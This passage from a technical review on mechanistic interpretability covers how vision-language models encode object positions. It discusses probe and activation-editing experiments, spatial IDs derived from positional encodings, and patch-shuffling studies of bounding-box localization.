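| Random directions, best α for each example | 65% | 13.1% | 57% | 9.6% |
| Probe directions, best α for each example | 82% | 54.5% | 72% | 40.2% |
| Probe directions, one α for all examples | 77% | 42.6% | 65% | 26.8% |
| Probe directions, α = 6, all examples tested again | 71% | 36.9% | 54% | 22.6% |

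The rise from 60% to 82% is an upper bound, because it requires choosing the best strength for each example after seeing the answer. The first four rows are also calculated as if the edit never made a correct answer wrong. When the researchers retested every example, the edit made 6.4% of Qwen2-VL-2B's correct answers wrong and 18.5% of Gemma's, which left Gemma with almost no net gain.

The probe directions clearly help more than random ones, but it is less clear that they amplify the layout. As described, the edit adds the same vectors to every patch, so it doesn't increase the difference between left and right patches. Later layers could still respond differently to the two, or the edit could make the model rely more on position in general. Edits using a left-right probe also corrected 33% of above-below mistakes, nearly as many as edits using an above-below probe (35%). Cui, Prakash and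 colleagues interpret this as a shared code for "first" and "second", although a general boost to spatial information would also explain it.

### Location in the object's word

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for the layout in the models' activations for the words of the question. They asked models whether one object was to the left or right of another, first with a photograph and then with its mirror image. They then copied activations from the mirror-image run into the original run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards the mirror-image answer.

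Copying the image patches had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth. Copying all the text tokens mattered more in later layers. Copying only the words for the two objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. The models therefore seem to transfer each object's location from the picture to its word, and then work with the words.

To isolate the location, Kang and colleagues made pictures with an object in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. Let φ(o; i, j) be the activation of the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j), and let φ̄(o) be its average over all 16 cells. The spatial ID of the cell is

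Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σ_o [φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o)],

where N is the number of objects. As with binding vectors in language models, the objects' own features largely cancel out, which leaves the effect of the location.

The resulting 16 vectors formed a rough grid when the researchers plotted them along their horizontal and vertical directions. The activations for the words "left" and "right" were each closer to the IDs for the matching side of the picture. But in some of the 11 models, the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated, so these models may partly confuse the two axes.

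### From positional encoding to spatial ID

A short derivation suggests where these IDs come from. A vision transformer knows where a patch is only through its positional encoding, as *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) explains. Suppose that a patch at place p has the vector

x_p = s_p + Pψ(p),

where s_p describes what the patch shows, ψ(p) is its positional encoding, and the matrix P converts this encoding into the language model's space. Suppose also that the word "dog" attends only to the patch p\* where the dog is. Attention then adds Wx_p\* to the word, where W combines the attention head's value and output weights. If the dog looks the same everywhere, subtracting the average over all places cancels s_p, which leaves

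Δ(p\*) ≈ WP(ψ(p\*) − ψ̄),

where ψ̄ is the average positional encoding. WP is the same for every object and place, so a spatial ID is roughly a linear image of the positional encoding.

Kang and colleagues checked this by predicting the IDs from positional encodings with a linear map. Limited to three dimensions, the map reached an R² of 0.85 to 0.90 in the three models they tested, though they measured this on the same positions they used to fit the map. With two dimensions, R² was 0.46 to 0.61. They suggest that the third dimension may be radial, so the IDs would also record an object's distance from the centre.

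The derivation can't explain every such ID, because similar vectors mark when an object appears in a video even in models that receive frame timing only as text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the derivation a minimal sketch of what may be a more complicated process.

### Moving an object by editing its word

To test whether the IDs causally affect answers, Kang and colleagues subtracted the ID for one side of the picture from an object's word and added the ID for the other side. This reversed the answer in a median of about 64% of cases across the 11 models. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%.

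The researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own activation, and edits this large may be why random vectors changed so many answers. The location of the edit also mattered. In Qwen-7B, IDs from object words reversed 72% of answers when added to object words and 48% when added to the words "left" and "right".

Changing one vector moved a whole object, as a list of object pointers predicts for the single-entry edit. The edits also changed answers in ways that a simple label such as "on the left" couldn't explain. Moving an object's ID away from another object's made the model more likely to answer "far", and moving it between two others made "in between" more likely. The words therefore seem to hold coordinates in a shared frame, which would make them a list of objects with positions rather than pure pointers.

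In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this frame apparently has only two dimensions. IDs that differed in height changed the model's answers about "above" and "below", and also about "in front" and "behind".

### Object patches as containers

Drawing a box around an object requires more precision than deciding which of two objects is further left. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 for the coordinates of these boxes in COCO photographs. They counted an answer as a success if its overlap with the correct box passed a threshold, and averaged the success rates over a lenient, a medium and a strict threshold.

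At the language model's input, they removed patches by replacing them with an average patch vector from a large collection of other pictures. In another experiment, they kept the patches but shuffled their order:

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Remove the object's patches | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Remove a random 16% of all patches | 33.7% | 43.8% | 70.5% |
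| Shuffle the patches within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle all patches | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The object's patches usually made up less than 16% of the total, so the number of removed patches doesn't explain the difference. The models also don't need every patch of the object. When the researchers removed only the patches inside the outermost layer, InternVL's score barely changed, at 72.4%.

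Schaumlöffel and colleagues then enlarged objects by copying randomly chosen patches from them into the surrounding background. The copies were out of place, so an eye might appear below a mouth, but the predicted boxes still grew to include them. The researchers conclude that an object's patches form a container, meaning that the region they cover determines the box, largely regardless of how they are arranged inside it.

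The claim fits LLaVA much better than InternVL, where the arrangement clearly matters: shuffling the patches within an object cut the score almost in half. In all three models, though, the enlarged boxes are good evidence for a map. The empty-space test calls for copying object patches into the background, and this edit made the models assign more space to the object. However, the edit came before the language model's first layer, so the model could still have gathered the enlarged object into a single entry before writing its box.

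### Where the language model gets its coordinates

The enlarged boxes also conflict with the idea that the language model gets the layout mainly from the vision encoder. If a copied patch carries a code for its location, that code gives the patch's original location, so a model that relied only on these codes should not extend the box. The language model must also be using the patch's position in the token sequence, from which it can work out the row and column.

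Schaumlöffel and colleagues found further evidence for this with probes that predicted each patch's exact row and column. After the projector, the probes could identify little except the corners of the picture. They were much more accurate within the language model, peaking around layers 12 and 13 in the LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL. The researchers conclude that the language model reconstructs the grid.

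A separate group reached the opposite conclusion about left and right. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, left every pixel in place and mirrored only the vision encoder's positional encoding. In a grid W columns wide, a patch in column w received the code for column

w' = W − 1 − w,

counting from zero. If the model takes left and right from these codes, it should answer as though someone had flipped the picture.

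With the edit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers matched those for the flipped picture on 93.2% of the left-right questions, compared with 8.6% without it. The match was 84.3% in InternVL3-2B. Mirroring the positions that the language model assigns to the patches changed at most about 3% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped picture. This second test is weak in Qwen2.5-VL, where mirroring hardly alters the encoding, but much stronger in InternVL3. Reversing the order of the patches in each row also changed very few answers in either model.

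The first effect is partly due to disruption. With only two possible answers, anything that disrupts the model's processing can reverse its answer, and shifting the codes by half the picture's width also reversed most answers. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore compared random rearrangements of the columns. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than those that preserved it, by 19 to 31 percentage points, so the answers partly follow the codes.

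### Different questions and different edits

Differences in task explain much of the disagreement about where the language model gets position information. To tell left from right, a model needs only a rough position, which the vision encoder's code can supply. Cui, Prakash and colleagues' probes chose among three positions, while LLaVA's grid has 24 columns, so a code can be precise enough for those probes but too vague to identify a column. A bounding box requires precise edges, and the order of the tokens gives the language model an exact grid for locating them.

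The two InternVL results fit this explanation. The models are from the same series and have closely related vision encoders, but reordering the patches destroyed one model's boxes and barely changed the other's left-right answers. The comparison isn't exact, because Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the patches at random while Cui, Yang and colleagues reversed their order.

The form of the question also determines where a layout is useful. "Is the dog to the left of the cat?" names both objects, so the model can look up each object's location and store it at the word for that object. With "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?", the model has a location and must find a feature, but it has no word for the missing square, so it has to go back to the patches to find the colour. This may explain why swapping patches in late layers still changed the answers in one study, but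 stopped changing them after the middle layers in the other.

Removing patches and swapping them also test different things. Removing the patches that show a cup removes the evidence that there is a cup to locate. Removal cut InternVL's score for naming objects from 83.3% to 33.2%, so the drop in localization partly reflects a failure to recognise the object. The drop shows that the object's patches are necessary for locating it, but not that they alone hold its position. Swapping squares leaves the objects recognisable, but the squares' codes then conflict with the background and the order of the tokens. If the model combines these sources, the background and token order may outweigh the squares' codes.

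The findings can therefore describe successive stages. The patches provide a map, and the model copies the positions of the objects it needs into the words for those objects. To produce a bounding box, it also has to determine which patches belong to the object, perhaps using the grouping signal that vision transformers already provide. This account combines results from different models, and no one has traced all the stages in a single model.

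In the derivation of spatial IDs, a word gets its location from the object's own patches, so swapping just those patches should swap the IDs. However, swapping only the squares did not reliably change the answers to questions about colour. Repeating that swap with a question that names both objects would show whether the derivation is wrong or whether the model answers the colour question without using the IDs.

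These experiments leave the other tests of maps and pointers mostly open. The swaps involved at most three objects, so they can't show whether positions run out or interfere as the number of objects grows. The studies also didn't compare near and distant parts of one object, or make identical objects cross paths.

### Coordinates or a map of objects

A background patch may carry only its own row and column, which don't depend on what the picture shows. A probe that learns to label patches in the left columns "left" would do so whatever the picture, so the strips would appear even for a bare wall. A probe trained on patches along a diagonal would likewise produce diagonal strips.

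The appendix on positional encoding by Cui, Prakash and colleagues supports this objection for Gemma. Gemma's vision encoder adds a learned vector for each position to the patches before the first attention layer. At that point, a probe already gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 on background patches in the same columns as a square, compared with 0.20 elsewhere. The background patches in these strips can't contain information about the squares, because no patch has received information from another yet.

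Qwen2-VL's vision encoder adds no such vector. It uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two patches are, so information about a patch's position can come only from other patches. A probe for position was no better than guessing at the start, but its accuracy reached 91% after five layers and 100% after ten. The strips emerged over the same layers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that patches in line with an object attend to it in similar ways, which would spread information about the object's position along rows and columns. The encoder might instead just compute each patch's own coordinates, for example from the edges of the picture.

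Another experiment separated the squares' coordinates from their order. The researchers moved the row of squares so that the right square in one picture was exactly where the left square was in another. A probe trained on both layouts had to label that place "right" in the first and "left" in the second. A probe using only coordinates could identify the other four places but would have to guess at this one, so its accuracy could be at most 5/6, or about 83%. Gemma's probe started at 80.8% and reached 99.6% by layer 15. The patches covering a square therefore come to encode its position relative to the other squares, but the experiment didn't test whether background patches do too.

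When the researchers swapped strips between shifted layouts, the model gave substantial probability both to the answer predicted by coordinates and to the one predicted by order. After they removed the vision encoder's code, the language model's own code produced almost exclusively the answer predicted by order. This matches the position IDs in Qwen models, which also follow an object's place among the others.

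A dense map doesn't need background patches to carry information about objects. The entry for an empty cell can be "white, column 2, row 11." The objection therefore counts against the claim that the background records the order of the objects, but not against a map itself. However, in a plain map, a square's own patches should determine its location, and the swaps suggest that they don't.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the background contains more than coordinates. Qwen2-VL-7B mostly gave the same answers when the squares had the wrong codes but the background came from the original picture. Its accuracy dropped to 60% when the squares had the code for the middle and the background came from an empty picture, although that background presumably still had its coordinates. The original background may have contained information about the squares. But the two edits also changed the squares'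 codes in different ways, which could explain the drop instead.
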